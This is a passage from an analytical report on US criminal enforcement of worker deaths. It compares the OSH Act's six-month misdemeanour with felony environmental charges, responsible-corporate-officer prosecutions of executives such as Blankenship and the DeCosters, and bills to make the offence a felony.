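Prosecutors depend on OSHA for most of their evidence, and until 2004 OSHA trained its inspectors only for civil investigations. Richard Fairfax, OSHA's enforcement director, told EHS Today he wanted two people in each area office who could handle criminal cases. Ron Hayes, who founded an organisation for the families of workers killed on the job, thought botched investigations were one reason the Justice Department declined so many cases.

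OSHA's staff also had reasons to avoid criminal work. According to Bailey and Yohay (2004), in *The New York Times Series on OSHA*, officials told the Times that head office valued large numbers of inspections and citations, and that a criminal case took time away from both. Some investigators complained that the Labor Department's lawyers would not refer a case unless the violations were "obscenely willful".

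Settlements that removed the word "willful" also benefited OSHA. Melissa Bailey and Stephen Yohay, who represented employers, wrote that OSHA usually got most of the proposed penalty, plus safety improvements beyond what it could have won in a contested case. They acknowledged that these deals may reduce the chance of a prosecution.

OSHA later began to discuss every death involving a willful violation with the Justice Department, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Beefs Up Criminal Enforcement Capabilities*. Another EHS Today article, *OSHA Criminal Referrals Reach 14-Year High*, describes new guidance on investigating deaths, which set out how inspectors should interview witnesses. By 2010 the Environmental Crimes Section had trained nearly 2,000 officials, including OSHA inspectors, other prosecutors and Labor Department lawyers.

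FindLaw's *OSHA Seeks to Step Up Enforcement of Criminal Penalties and High-Gravity Citations* reported 18 referrals in two years, the most for nearly 15 years. That is nine a year, compared with an average of about six from 1982 to 2002. The maximum sentence had not changed. Better training, closer contact with prosecutors or pressure from the press may have produced the increase, but the number of referrals alone is not enough to tell which.

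Lawyers who defend employers say instead that the numbers are low because many willful citations could not be proved beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction. In a civil case, OSHA only has to show a willful violation is more likely than not. Mavity warned that a "willful" classification does not by itself establish a crime. Bailey and Yohay hoped the Times articles would not cause a "rush to judgment", because a criminal investigation can take years and is hard on managers, witnesses and the victims' families.

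They are right about the standard of proof, and the acquittal over Cumpston's death may be an example, but none of them estimated how many citations would fail to meet it. A weak file is also poor evidence that the employer did nothing criminal, because if an inspector has collected only what a civil penalty requires, the case will look weak to a prosecutor whatever the employer knew.

### How much the six-month maximum explains

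Of the 1,091 cases from 1982 to 2002 that OSHA could legally have referred to prosecutors, it referred 119. Prosecutors pursued 51 of these and declined 68. Even if the low maximum caused every refusal, nearly nine in ten eligible cases would still have gone unprosecuted under a higher maximum, because OSHA never referred them.

That calculation covers only the maximum's direct effect on prosecutors. The maximum may also have discouraged OSHA from referring cases, since an official who expects prosecutors to refuse a case has little reason to spend hundreds of hours preparing it. If the Labor Department's lawyers sent only the worst cases because they knew prosecutors would not want the rest, the maximum was partly the reason. Nobody has measured this indirect effect, and it could be larger than the direct one.

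However, enforcement has increased at times while the maximum stayed the same. In 2015 the Justice Department signed an agreement with the Labor Department on prosecuting these cases and moved responsibility for them from its Fraud Section to its Environmental Crimes Section, which shares it with the department's local offices. By March 2020 federal prosecutors were investigating a record number of referrals, according to the Department of Justice Journal of Federal Law and Practice.

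In the same issue, Harris cited the AFL-CIO's 2019 report that there had been fewer than 100 prosecutions in five decades, and wrote that the low penalties "may explain" why there were so few. By April 2022 the federation's total was 115. At least 16 cases had been added in about three years, or more than five a year, roughly double the rate of the 1980s and 1990s. The numbers are small, and the federation may have changed how it counts, but the increase suggests that prosecutors will bring more misdemeanour cases when a specialist unit is responsible for them.

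The six-month maximum is probably a leading reason prosecutors decline sound cases, but a smaller part of why so few deaths lead to a charge. It matters least for managers and executives of large companies, because most of them do not count as employers and would not face the charge even if the maximum were ten years.

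## Similar conduct charged under felony laws

Some people who endangered workers have gone to prison for years because they also mishandled pollutants or lied to investigators, which allowed prosecutors to charge them with felonies under environmental law or the general criminal code. Most of these felonies apply to managers as well as employers, and none of those in the cases below required a death.

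### The cyanide tank

Allan Elias, a lawyer by training, owned Evergreen Resources, a fertiliser company near Soda Springs, Idaho. In August 1996 he wanted to store sulphuric acid in a 25,000-gallon steel tank. The tank had held waste from a cyanide process at his previous business, and one to two tons of cyanide-laced sludge had hardened inside it. He ordered four employees to wash out the sludge.

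Judge Nelson (2001) recounted in *United States of America v. Allen Elias* that one of the men, Bryan Smith, then repeatedly asked for safety equipment, and Elias provided none. Scott Dominguez, who was 20, and Darrin Weaver went into the tank in their ordinary work clothes and came out about fifteen minutes later with sore throats. The next morning the men told Elias about their symptoms, and Smith asked again for equipment. Elias said he would get it but told them to finish cleaning the tank that morning.

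About 45 minutes after going back in, Dominguez collapsed. His co-workers could not get him out through the 22-inch manhole, and he stayed in the tank for nearly an hour, according to the Department of Justice's *Idaho Man Given Longest-Ever Sentence for Environmental Crime* (2000). The fire chief asked Elias whether the tank could contain cyanide, and Elias said he knew of nothing but water and sludge. He said no again when the doctor at the local hospital asked about cyanide. The doctor sent for an antidote anyway, and Dominguez survived with permanent brain damage.

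Elias then borrowed a safety manual from a neighbouring company, used it to write the permit that OSHA's rules required for work in the tank, and backdated the permit. Weeks later he had a new employee move and bury the sludge, again without precautions.

OSHA had warned Elias for years about sending people into enclosed spaces without tests or equipment, and it cited him for willful violations. But because Dominguez lived, Elias had not committed the death offence, which could have added at most six months to his sentence. Prosecutors instead charged him with four felonies: one count of knowing endangerment, two of illegally disposing of hazardous waste and one of making a false statement about the permit. A jury convicted him of all four in 1999, and the judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison, then the longest sentence for an environmental crime.

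The false permit is an even closer comparison, because two federal laws made the same lie a crime. The OSH Act's false-statement offence has a six-month maximum. Uhlmann, one of the lead prosecutors, explained that they charged the general federal offence instead because it allowed five years. The judge imposed the full five years on that count.

On appeal, the court upheld Elias's convictions and prison term but cancelled an order that he pay Dominguez $6.3 million. Nelson held that the restitution law did not cover hazardous-waste crimes. The law did cover false statements, but Elias's lie about the permit had not caused Dominguez's injuries. Cruden still listed the payment as part of the sentence when he testified to Congress in 2010, nine years after the court struck it down.

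### What knowing endangerment requires

Congress made knowing endangerment a felony in the main federal laws on hazardous waste, water pollution and air pollution. Under the hazardous-waste law used against Elias, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly handled hazardous waste illegally, for example by storing it without a permit, and knew at the time that he was putting another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum is 15 years in prison and a fine of $250,000 for a person or $1 million for an organisation. Elias received more than 15 years because the judge could add together sentences for separate counts.

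Knowing endangerment does not require an injury, so two people who knowingly create the same danger face the same charge whether or not anyone dies. The federal sentencing guidelines apply to this offence but not to the death offence. According to a note in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual*, a death or serious injury may justify a sentence above the usual range.

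Cruden told Congress that the death offence requires a more culpable state of mind than the environmental crimes. That is true of the underlying violation, because a defendant in a hazardous-waste case can be convicted without knowing the law, as long as they knew the facts.

But knowing endangerment is harder to prove in another way, because the defendant must be aware or believe that his conduct is "substantially certain" to cause danger of death or serious injury. An employer who honestly thought his own method was safe could still be guilty of the death offence, but that belief, if the jury accepted it, would defeat a charge of knowing endangerment.

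Sentences under these felony laws are often far below the maximum. According to the Department of Justice, a Texas man who dumped laboratory cyanide was sentenced to 24 months after pleading guilty to knowing endangerment in 2022. No version of the workplace death offence would have covered his conduct, because the emergency crews he endangered were not his employees.

### Executives and a plant manager in Georgia

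The hazardous-waste law applies to "any person", so it covered Alfred Taylor, who managed a chemical plant in Brunswick, Georgia, for part of 1993. His job was much like those of Doig and Shear, who escaped liability under the OSH Act because they were employees. Prosecutors charged Taylor alongside Christian Hansen, who founded the plant's parent company and ran it until April 1993, and Hansen's son Randall, who then took over as chief executive.

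The plant used mercury to make bleach, caustic soda and acid. Its wastewater system kept failing, and water contaminated with mercury, chlorine and caustic soda flooded the rooms where people worked. OSHA inspected in August 1992 after an employee complained. It found a willful violation and made the company build raised wooden walkways, but the flooding continued. The parent company was bankrupt. According to the government's Supreme Court brief in *Hansen v. United States* (Olson, Sansonetti and colleagues), the three men knew about the conditions but wanted to keep the plant running until they found a buyer.

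No worker died, so the death offence did not apply. A jury convicted all three men of knowing endangerment and other environmental crimes. The judge sentenced Christian Hansen to 108 months in prison, Taylor to 78 and Randall Hansen to 46. The Eleventh Circuit found no merit in their appeals in *United States of America v. Christian A. Hansen* (2001).

The jury could convict a supervisor of the hazardous-waste crimes only if the violation fell within his area of authority, he had the power to prevent it, and he knowingly failed to do so. For the endangerment count, prosecutors also had to prove that each man was himself aware of the danger, and what his colleagues knew did not count against him.

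Randall Hansen argued that he had no authority to close the plant or pay for repairs because the company was bankrupt. The appeals court answered that he had received daily reports on the plant's problems, had apparently misled the board about them, and had not asked the board or the bankruptcy court to close it. Taylor had recommended closing the plant, at least long enough to rebuild part of it, and Randall had told him, "They won't let me do it." Taylor still received a longer sentence than Randall, even though the jury had convicted him on fewer counts.

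### Six cases against one company

McWane, a privately owned, Alabama-based maker of cast-iron pipe, faced both kinds of case. At least 4,600 workers were injured at its plants from 1995 to 2003. After the New York Times and PBS's *Frontline* reported on the company in January 2003, the Justice Department investigated five of its plants. The table includes an earlier case over a death at one of those plants.

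| Plant | Subject of the case | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler Pipe, Texas, 2002 | Death of a worker | OSH Act | $250,000 fine |
| Tyler Pipe, Texas, 2005 | Air pollution | Clean Air Act | $4.5 million |
| Union Foundry, Alabama, 2005 | Death of a worker; illegal storage of hazardous waste | OSH Act and hazardous-waste law | $3.5 million fine and a $750,000 community project |
| Pacific States, Utah | Air pollution | Clean Air Act | $3 million; prison for one manager |
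| Atlantic States, New Jersey, 2006 | Pollution; hiding injuries and obstructing inspectors | Clean Water and Clean Air Acts, conspiracy, obstruction, false statements | $8 million fine; prison for four managers |
| McWane Cast Iron Pipe, Alabama, 2005 | Water pollution | Clean Water Act and other laws | Convictions reversed on appeal in 2007 |

Tyler Pipe paid 18 times as much for polluting the air as it had for a willful safety violation that crushed a worker to death. The limit on fines does not explain the difference, because the court could have fined the company $500,000 for the death, twice what it paid.

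In the Union Foundry case, Reginald Elston died in August 2000 when a conveyor without its safety guard pulled him in. Uhlmann gives the penalty as $4.25 million under the OSH Act, but Cruden's fuller account shows that this sum included the community project and that the company also pleaded guilty to a hazardous-waste crime. The fine exceeded the ordinary $500,000 limit because McWane agreed to base it on twice the loss, measured by what Elston's family might have won in a civil suit. Uhlmann doubted that prosecutors could count on this method if a company contested it.

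Four managers went to prison in the Atlantic States case. Prosecutors accused them of dumping oily waste into the Delaware River and hiding injuries from OSHA. A forklift had killed one worker at the plant, but prosecutors did not charge anyone with a willful safety violation that killed a worker. After an eight-month trial, the jury convicted the company and four of the five managers on trial.

The judge sentenced the plant manager, John Prisque, to 70 months in prison, according to WaterWorld's *Company, managers sentenced for environmental, worker safety crimes* (2009). Scott Faubert, who ran human resources, received 41 months, the maintenance superintendent 30 and the finishing manager six. The shortest sentence equalled the maximum for a first conviction for a willful safety violation that kills a worker.

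Faubert's case shows how much the choice of charge can matter. The jury convicted him of obstructing and lying to investigators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Former manager at N.J. pipe plant gets 41 months* (2009). As a human resources manager, he would almost certainly not count as an "employer" under the OSH Act, so prosecutors could hardly have charged him under it for a worker's death.

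In *United States v. Maury* (2012), the Third Circuit upheld the convictions, the prison terms and the $8 million fine, nine years after the indictment. The Alabama convictions failed on appeal because of a dispute about which waters the Clean Water Act covers, which was unrelated to whether the plant was safe to work in.

Uhlmann credited the prosecutions with changing McWane. Dozens of employees told *Frontline* in 2008 that the company now made safety a priority. But the prosecutions began at the same time as the bad publicity, and either could have caused the change. Uhlmann, whose former office brought the cases, conceded that "only time will tell" whether the change was real.

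### The 2005 initiative and large companies

The McWane investigation was the pilot for the Justice Department's 2005 worker endangerment initiative, which was based on the idea that companies breaking environmental law may be breaking safety law too. OSHA identified companies that might be violating both, and prosecutors, OSHA inspectors and Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agents reviewed the information together to choose which to investigate.

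One result was a federal case over the explosion at Motiva's Delaware refinery, where OSHA had settled without a referral. The acid that killed Jeffrey Davis had also spilled into the Delaware River and killed nearly 3,000 fish and crabs. In 2005 Motiva pleaded guilty to negligently endangering its workers under the Clean Air Act and knowingly discharging a pollutant under the Clean Water Act. It received a $10 million fine and three years' probation. The fine was 20 times the ordinary limit for the death offence, although the negligent endangerment charge was only a misdemeanour.

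An explosion at BP's Texas City plant killed 15 people in 2005. In the first criminal case under the Clean Air Act's general duty clause, BP pleaded guilty to breaching the clause and paid a record $50 million. The OSH Act has an equivalent clause, but breaching it is not a crime.

The initiative also produced a case somewhat like Elias's. In March 2002 hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas from decaying feathers, put a worker at a Tyson Foods plant in hospital. Managers knew the gas was present but did not do enough to protect or train the staff. In October 2003 gas from the same machine killed Jason Kelley, a maintenance worker. Prosecutors charged Tyson with willfully violating a safety rule and causing a death, and the court imposed probation and the maximum fine of $500,000.

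The choice of statute explains only part of the difference between Tyson's fine and Elias's 17-year sentence. Elias personally gave the order, heard the complaints and lied to the people trying to save Dominguez. At Tyson, the knowledge was spread among corporate safety staff and regional managers, and the defendant was a corporation.

The felony provisions of the environmental laws also cover individuals, yet in the Motiva and BP cases only the companies pleaded guilty. At Atlantic States, the most senior person to go to prison ran a single plant. The Hansens ran a whole company, but it was bankrupt, and both were closely involved with the plant. A longer maximum sentence therefore does not seem enough to put executives of large companies in prison if prosecutors cannot show what those executives knew.

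### Cases with no pollutant and no lie

Cruden and Uhlmann wanted heavier penalties, so they chose their most striking cases. Because neither reported how often prosecutors lost such cases or what sentence a typical defendant received, their examples don't show how often felony charges achieve results like these.

Environmental charges are also unavailable for many workplace dangers. Too little oxygen in a tank can kill a worker as surely as cyanide gas. But if Elias's tank had been clean and only short of oxygen, prosecutors could not have charged him with knowing endangerment, because there would have been no hazardous waste. They could have charged only the false permit.

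The case against Elias nearly failed over environmental law, even though the tank contained cyanide. Elias argued that the definition of hazardous waste was too vague and that Idaho's own waste programme had displaced the federal law. After the jury found that Elias knew he was endangering his workers, the trial judge accepted part of the second argument and dismissed two counts, but later reinstated them.

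When a case involves no pollutant, prosecutors can bring felony charges over a lie instead, as they did over false records at Didion Milling, the Wisconsin mill where five workers died. Without a pollutant or a lie, they can usually charge only the willful violation that caused the death, which carries at most six months. The 2015 agreement with the Labor Department gave these cases to the specialists who had run the initiative, but it could not change the sentences available.

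Most outcomes since then have been fines, restitution and probation for companies. Regina Elsea, aged 20, died after a robotic arm struck her at an Alabama factory in 2016, according to the Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. Her employer, Ajin, had to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution. Fabcon, a maker of concrete panels, paid the $500,000 maximum after a pneumatic door closed on a worker's head, according to the Department of Justice's *Ohio Company Sentenced for Violating OSHA Rule Leading to Worker's Death*.

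A small Massachusetts concrete company received 18 months' probation and was ordered to pay $115,000 in restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Company Sentenced for Violating OSHA Rule Leading to Worker's Death* (2026).

Westfair Online reports that Finbar O'Neill, a contractor, received three months in prison. He pleaded guilty after a worker died at his company's building site in Poughkeepsie, New York, in 2017. Prosecutors told the judge that the crime was "technically a misdemeanor" but extremely serious.

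## Misdemeanour convictions of executives under other laws

The death offence covers almost no individuals except owners like O'Neill. Food, drug and mine-safety laws have misdemeanours that also cover the executives of large companies. Prosecutors have used them to imprison a coal company's chief executive for a year and to convict three drug-company executives, who as a result paid a total of $34.5 million and lost much of their ability to work in the industry. These cases are the best evidence that executives can't ignore a misdemeanour.

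### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

In the early 1940s Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, put its own label on them and shipped them to other states. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, "any person" who ships impure or mislabelled drugs across state lines commits a misdemeanour. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Dotterweich, without claiming that he knew about the shipments. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted him.

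An appeals court threw out the conviction because it thought the law covered an individual only if the company was a front for him. Debevoise later applied a similar test under the OSH Act. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading of the drug law by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that if the law exempted them, companies could treat fines as a licence fee for an illegitimate business. He held that the offence covers everyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal shipment, whether or not they knew it was illegal. He left it to prosecutors, judges and juries to decide which employees that included.

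This became the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to John Park, president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found mouse droppings and gnawed packaging in a Baltimore warehouse, and some food there was still contaminated the following March. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

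Chief Justice Burger explained that once prosecutors have shown that the company broke the law, they need more than an officer's job title to convict him. They must prove that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so.

The officer can reply that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. He has to produce some evidence of this, but prosecutors must still prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power. Park never asked the trial judge to put this defence to the jury, and it might not have helped him. Burger noted that even if a president cannot control daily conditions in 874 shops, he may be able to handle basic sanitation in 16 warehouses. The 1970 letter had also warned Park that his system of delegation was not working.

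### Strict liability and light penalties

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind. Courts make an exception for some laws that protect public health, partly because customers cannot check food and drugs themselves and sellers are better placed to prevent harm.

Courts also accept strict liability because the penalties are light. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit explained that a public-welfare law need not require a guilty mind if Congress intended that, the penalty is "relatively small" and a conviction does not gravely damage the offender's reputation. The court considered a maximum of one year in prison small, and contrasted it with a two-year maximum for a felony, which another appeals court had ruled was not small.

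Prosecutors therefore accept a low maximum sentence in return for not having to prove what an executive knew, which is often the hardest part of a case against someone at the top of a large company. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit the food and drug offence to willful or grossly negligent violations, but a conference committee removed the change. A legislature that wanted to make the heads of AI companies strictly liable would probably have to keep the maximum sentence low too.

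Under the OSH Act, prosecutors got the light penalty without the easier proof.

| | Food and drug misdemeanour | Mine-safety misdemeanour | OSH Act death offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can commit it | Any person, including an officer with the power to prevent the violation | A mine's "operator", which can include a chief executive | An employer |
| State of mind | None required | Willful | Willful |
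| Must someone die? | No | No | Yes, an employee |
| Maximum prison term for a first conviction | One year | One year | Six months |

### The Purdue executives

In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to a felony over its marketing of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Its employees had promoted the drug as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers, with intent to defraud or mislead. Three senior executives, Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. They admitted that they had the authority to prevent or correct the false claims. Prosecutors did not have to show that the executives knew about the claims.

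The judge sentenced each man to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine. The judge also ordered them to give up a total of about $34.5 million of their pay from Purdue, roughly 2,300 times their combined fines.

Several months later, the Department of Health and Human Services decided to exclude them from federal health programmes. Medicare and the other programmes will not pay for anything an excluded person supplies, which in effect prevents him from working for a company that sells to them. The usual exclusion after a misdemeanour of this kind is three years. The department's inspector general first set theirs at 20 years, then reduced it to 15 because the men had helped the authorities fight abuse of the drug. An appeals board cut it to 12 after finding no evidence that the misbranding had harmed patients.

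The executives argued that the government could not impose a "career-ending" penalty for a crime that requires no guilty mind. Judge Ginsburg answered in the D.C. Circuit's *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012) that exclusion is not a criminal penalty, and that the government may refuse to deal with executives who could have prevented a fraud against it but did not. The court upheld the department's power to exclude the men but sent the case back because the department had not explained why they deserved four times the usual period. The earlier cases the department relied on involved felonies or jail time.

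The one-year maximum for the crime thus did not limit the other consequences of a conviction for the executives. Most of the harm to them came from the order to repay their earnings and from a civil law that Congress wrote to protect public health programmes from untrustworthy suppliers. The OSH Act's penalty section has no similar provision, so it does not bar an employer convicted of the death offence from running a business.

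### Jail for the DeCosters

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006 to 2010, their tests of hens and barns found salmonella increasingly often. They had eliminated the bacteria from their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice, but they did not carry out the same measures effectively in Iowa. Before July 2010 the company tested its eggs only once, after an outbreak at a restaurant that bought them, and the result was negative.

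In 2010 about 56,000 Americans fell ill after eating contaminated eggs, according to a federal estimate, and officials traced the outbreak to Quality Egg. FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. Employees had also bribed a federal inspector to release substandard eggs. The company pleaded guilty to two felonies and a misdemeanour, and the DeCosters each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers.

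In April 2015 the judge sentenced both men to three months in prison and fined each $100,000. They also received a year of probation, as Jordan reported in *Federal appeals court upholds prison time for former Iowa egg farm owners* (2016). The judge called their safety procedures "egregious" and found that the men knew employees had deceived and bribed inspectors.

The DeCosters argued on appeal that the Constitution did not allow prison for a violation they had not known about. The government had conceded that its investigation had found nobody at Quality Egg who knew the eggs were contaminated. The Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences two to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Murphy wrote that the law did not require the DeCosters to know they were breaking it. Judge Gruender, who later wrote the opinion in Fastrack's appeal, read *Park* as requiring at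 least negligence and agreed with the result because the DeCosters had been negligent. He and Judge Beam, who dissented, thought that jailing an officer solely for what a subordinate did would raise serious constitutional problems.

The full court refused to rehear the case in September 2016, though three of its judges wanted to, according to *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*, by the law firm Katten. The decision strongly supports jailing an executive who was careless, but it does not settle whether a court may jail one who did nothing wrong.

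### Don Blankenship and the Upper Big Branch mine

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Don Blankenship was chairman and chief executive of Massey Energy, which owned the mine. According to the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Blankenship* (2017), federal inspectors had found 549 violations there in 2009, and Blankenship received daily reports of the mine's citations. A senior safety official had warned him of the risks and described the attitude at many Massey mines as "if you can get the footage, we can pay the fines". In one memo, Blankenship told supervisors to "run coal" instead of building ventilation structures.

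Chris Blanchard, who ran the mine, told a grand jury that Blankenship had said it was "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines". At trial, Blanchard testified that he and Blankenship had not conspired to break those laws, and that prosecutors had threatened to charge him if he did not appear before the grand jury.

After a six-week trial, the jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to willfully violate mine-safety standards. It acquitted him of making false statements to financial regulators and of securities fraud, both felonies. In April 2016 the judge gave him the maximum sentence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, and the appeals court upheld it.

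This case is the most similar of the three to the death offence. The mine-safety law also requires a willful violation, and the Fourth Circuit held that "reckless disregard" for whether an action would break a safety standard can be willful. That standard is close to the "plain indifference" that is enough under the OSH Act.

Prosecutors still had two advantages that the OSH Act would not have given them. The trial judge's instructions applied to anyone "with supervisory authority at or over a mine", which covered a chief executive who closely supervised its operations and staffing. Doig and Shear had such authority too, but the OSH Act did not cover them. The prosecutors also had to prove only that Blankenship had conspired to break safety standards, not that the conspiracy caused the explosion.

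In *Blankenship sentenced to a year in Federal prison*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of West Virginia, said the sentence let executives know that they could not take chances with miners' lives. The office said this on the day of the sentencing, before any executive could have changed his behaviour in response. When Blankenship was pressing the mine for more coal, he could already have gone to prison for a year for breaking the safety rules, and that did not stop him. He may have thought a conviction too unlikely to worry about. If so, his case is a poor test of how executives respond to a misdemeanour that prosecutors regularly charge.

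### Why these convictions mattered to the defendants

The food and drug law and the mine-safety law both allowed prosecutors to convict individual executives. When only the company is liable, its shareholders pay the fine and the executives may lose nothing, so Blankenship could regard fines as a cost of producing coal. A prison term, even a short one, is different because the company cannot serve it for him.

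Publicity probably mattered too, though it is harder to separate from the other consequences. Blankenship was still contesting his conviction in 2021, years after his prison term had ended, which suggests that he did not consider it trivial. According to Justia's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021), he based that challenge on documents that prosecutors should have given him before the trial under Justice Department policies.

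But if these convictions are effective because of publicity, one of the legal arguments for strict liability is weaker. The Eighth Circuit upheld the DeCosters' sentences partly because a misdemeanour did not gravely damage their reputations. Supporters of the doctrine cannot easily tell judges that a conviction does little harm to an executive's reputation while telling legislators that executives will work hard to avoid one.

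### Rarity and punishment without fault

These cases show that executives can be imprisoned for a misdemeanour, but not how often they are. Dotterweich received fines and probation, and Park's fines came to $250. The Eighth Circuit supported the DeCosters' prison terms by citing two earlier ones for officers convicted of the same kind of misdemeanour. One was three months, in a 1943 case that was also over bad eggs, and the other was nine months, in 2011. If prison terms are that rare, an executive who read the law carefully might still consider the risk small.

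The FDA may have contributed to this. Its procedures manual used to require evidence that an executive had known of and taken part in the violation before the agency would pursue a prosecution, according to Katten. The agency has since dropped that requirement, which was much stricter than the standard in *Park*. The 2025 executive order against overcriminalisation mainly targets strict liability, so it may discourage these prosecutions again.

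Critics also object that the doctrine punishes people who have done nothing wrong. In his dissent in *Dotterweich*, Justice Murphy wrote that guilt is personal, and that courts should not find a man guilty because of his position unless Congress has clearly authorized it. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief supporting the executives in the Purdue case, made a similar complaint in *Time for Supreme Court Review of Corporate “Status Crime” Legal Doctrine* (2012), saying they had lost their careers over marketing they did not know about.

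The objection is strongest in the Purdue case, because the government relied on the men's authority and never had to prove that they were at fault. It is weaker against the prison sentences, because the DeCosters had years of positive salmonella tests and the jury found that Blankenship had acted willfully. Gruender's reading of *Park* would answer much of the objection by requiring prosecutors to prove that the executive was negligent. Negligence would still be considerably easier to prove than a willful violation.

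## The bills to make the offence a felony

Since 2004, members of Congress have introduced at least 20 versions of a bill to make willful safety violations that kill workers a felony. Safety+Health's *House lawmakers reintroduce Protecting America's Workers Act* counted 16 attempts before February 2019, and sponsors have made at least four more since. None of these bills got out of committee. A separate bill did in July 2010, less than four months after the Upper Big Branch explosion, but it never became law.

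### The civil penalty and the prison term

Congress has been more willing to raise the civil penalties than the prison term. It raised the maximum for a willful violation to $70,000 in 1990 and later allowed adjustments for inflation, and the maximum is now $165,514, according to *Protecting America's Workers Act*, Sanders's summary of his 2026 bill. OSHA did not adjust the penalties in 2026, according to *Hawaii OSHA Keeps Penalty Levels Unchanged for 2026* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026).

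The 1990 increase was part of the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act, a law to reduce the federal deficit. That may have helped it pass, because higher monetary penalties bring in revenue. Supporters of a longer prison term could hardly present it as a budget measure, since it would raise no money, and they could not argue that inflation had eroded the original term.

### From Kennedy's bill to the mine bill

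Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the first *Protecting America's Workers Act* on 29 April 2004, four months after the New York Times published its investigation. The bill had 13 cosponsors, all Democrats (U.S. Congress, 2004). One was Jon Corzine of New Jersey, who had already sponsored his own bill on the penalty.

Kennedy and Representative Major Owens tried again in 2005. Their bill set a maximum of ten years in prison for a first offence and 20 for a second, according to ISHN's *Democrats aim to put more bite into OSHA enforcement* (2005). It also addressed practices the Times had exposed. It would have stopped OSHA from changing "willful" citations to "unclassified" ones after a death, and it would have given relatives a larger role in negotiations over penalties. That role might have allowed Patrick Walters's widow to object to the settlement over his death.

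By 2009 Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency. That April Lynn Woolsey, who chaired the House subcommittee on worker protection, introduced a new version of the bill, which she described at a hearing a week later (House Education and Labor Committee, *Are OSHA's Penalties Adequate to Deter Health and Safety Violations?*, 2009). It had a ten-year maximum sentence and covered willful violations that seriously injured a worker as well as those that killed one. By March 2010 the subcommittee had circulated changes to the bill. ISHN's *OSHA reform bill lowers the bar for prosecuting any officer or director* reported that the changes would let prosecutors charge "any officer or director" who knowingly broke a rule and caused a death.

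Supporters got a better opportunity after Upper Big Branch. On 1 July 2010 George Miller, who chaired the full committee, introduced the Miner Safety and Health Act. U.S. Congress' *H.R. 5663* (2010) lists 17 cosponsors. Most of the bill concerned mines, but one part would have raised the civil and criminal penalties in the OSH Act. David Michaels, then head of OSHA, defended the combination, telling the committee that the country's 350,000 miners badly needed better protection, but so did the 135 million workers OSHA covered in other industries, EHS Today reported.

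Three Labor Department leaders endorsed the bill at a hearing on 13 July. The main associations of safety professionals took opposing sides, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AIHA, ASSE Split on OSHA Reform Bill* (2010). The committee approved the bill 30 to 17 on 21 July. It was still awaiting action by the full House when that Congress ended, so it died.

### What the 2025 bill would change

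Representative Joe Courtney of Connecticut introduced the latest House version, H.R. 3036, on 28 April 2025. In House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *On Workers' Memorial Day, Reps. Scott, Courtney Lead Bill to Improve Workplace* (2025), he said that some of his friends died in a 2010 power plant explosion that killed six workers in Connecticut. The table compares current law with U.S. Congress' *Protecting America's Workers Act* (2025).

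| | Current law | H.R. 3036 |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Willful | Knowing |
| Link to the death | The violation caused it | The violation caused it or "significantly contributed" to it |
| Maximum prison term for a death | Six months; one year after an earlier conviction | Ten years; 20 after an earlier conviction |
| Maximum prison term for a serious injury | Not a crime | Five years; ten after an earlier conviction |
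| Who can commit the offence | An employer | An employer, including any officer or director |
| Maximum prison term for falsifying a safety record | Six months | Five years |
| Maximum civil penalty for a willful violation | $165,514 | $700,000 |

Senators Bernie Sanders and Tammy Baldwin introduced a Senate version, S. 4413, exactly a year after Courtney's. Sanders lists the same civil maximum and says the bill would authorise felony charges for knowing violations that kill or seriously injure a worker.

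The change from "willful" to "knowing" could matter as much as the longer sentence. If courts read "knowing" as they do in the hazardous-waste law, prosecutors would have to prove that an employer knew the facts, but not what he knew or thought about the legal requirement.

The injury provision would cover a case like that of Allan Elias, who sent Scott Dominguez into the cyanide tank. The bill defines serious bodily harm to include lasting damage to a mental faculty, so Dominguez's brain damage would qualify. Had the bill been law, Elias could have received up to five years for the injury under the OSH Act, a third of the maximum for knowing endangerment.

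The bill would make less difference to a company like Fastrack. The ordinary limits on criminal fines are the same for a felony as for a misdemeanour that results in death, so a company's maximum fine would still be $500,000. OSHA could impose a larger civil penalty than that for a single willful violation. The bill would still not cover the foreman who refused Eric Roach fall protection, unless he was also an officer or director of the company.

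Patrick Doig and Bruce Shear were not officers or directors, so the bill would not cover managers like them. It would cover the people above them, but prosecutors would still have to prove what those people knew.

The bill also leaves one of the original gaps open, because its criminal provisions do not cover breaches of the general duty clause.

### The opponents' case and the replies

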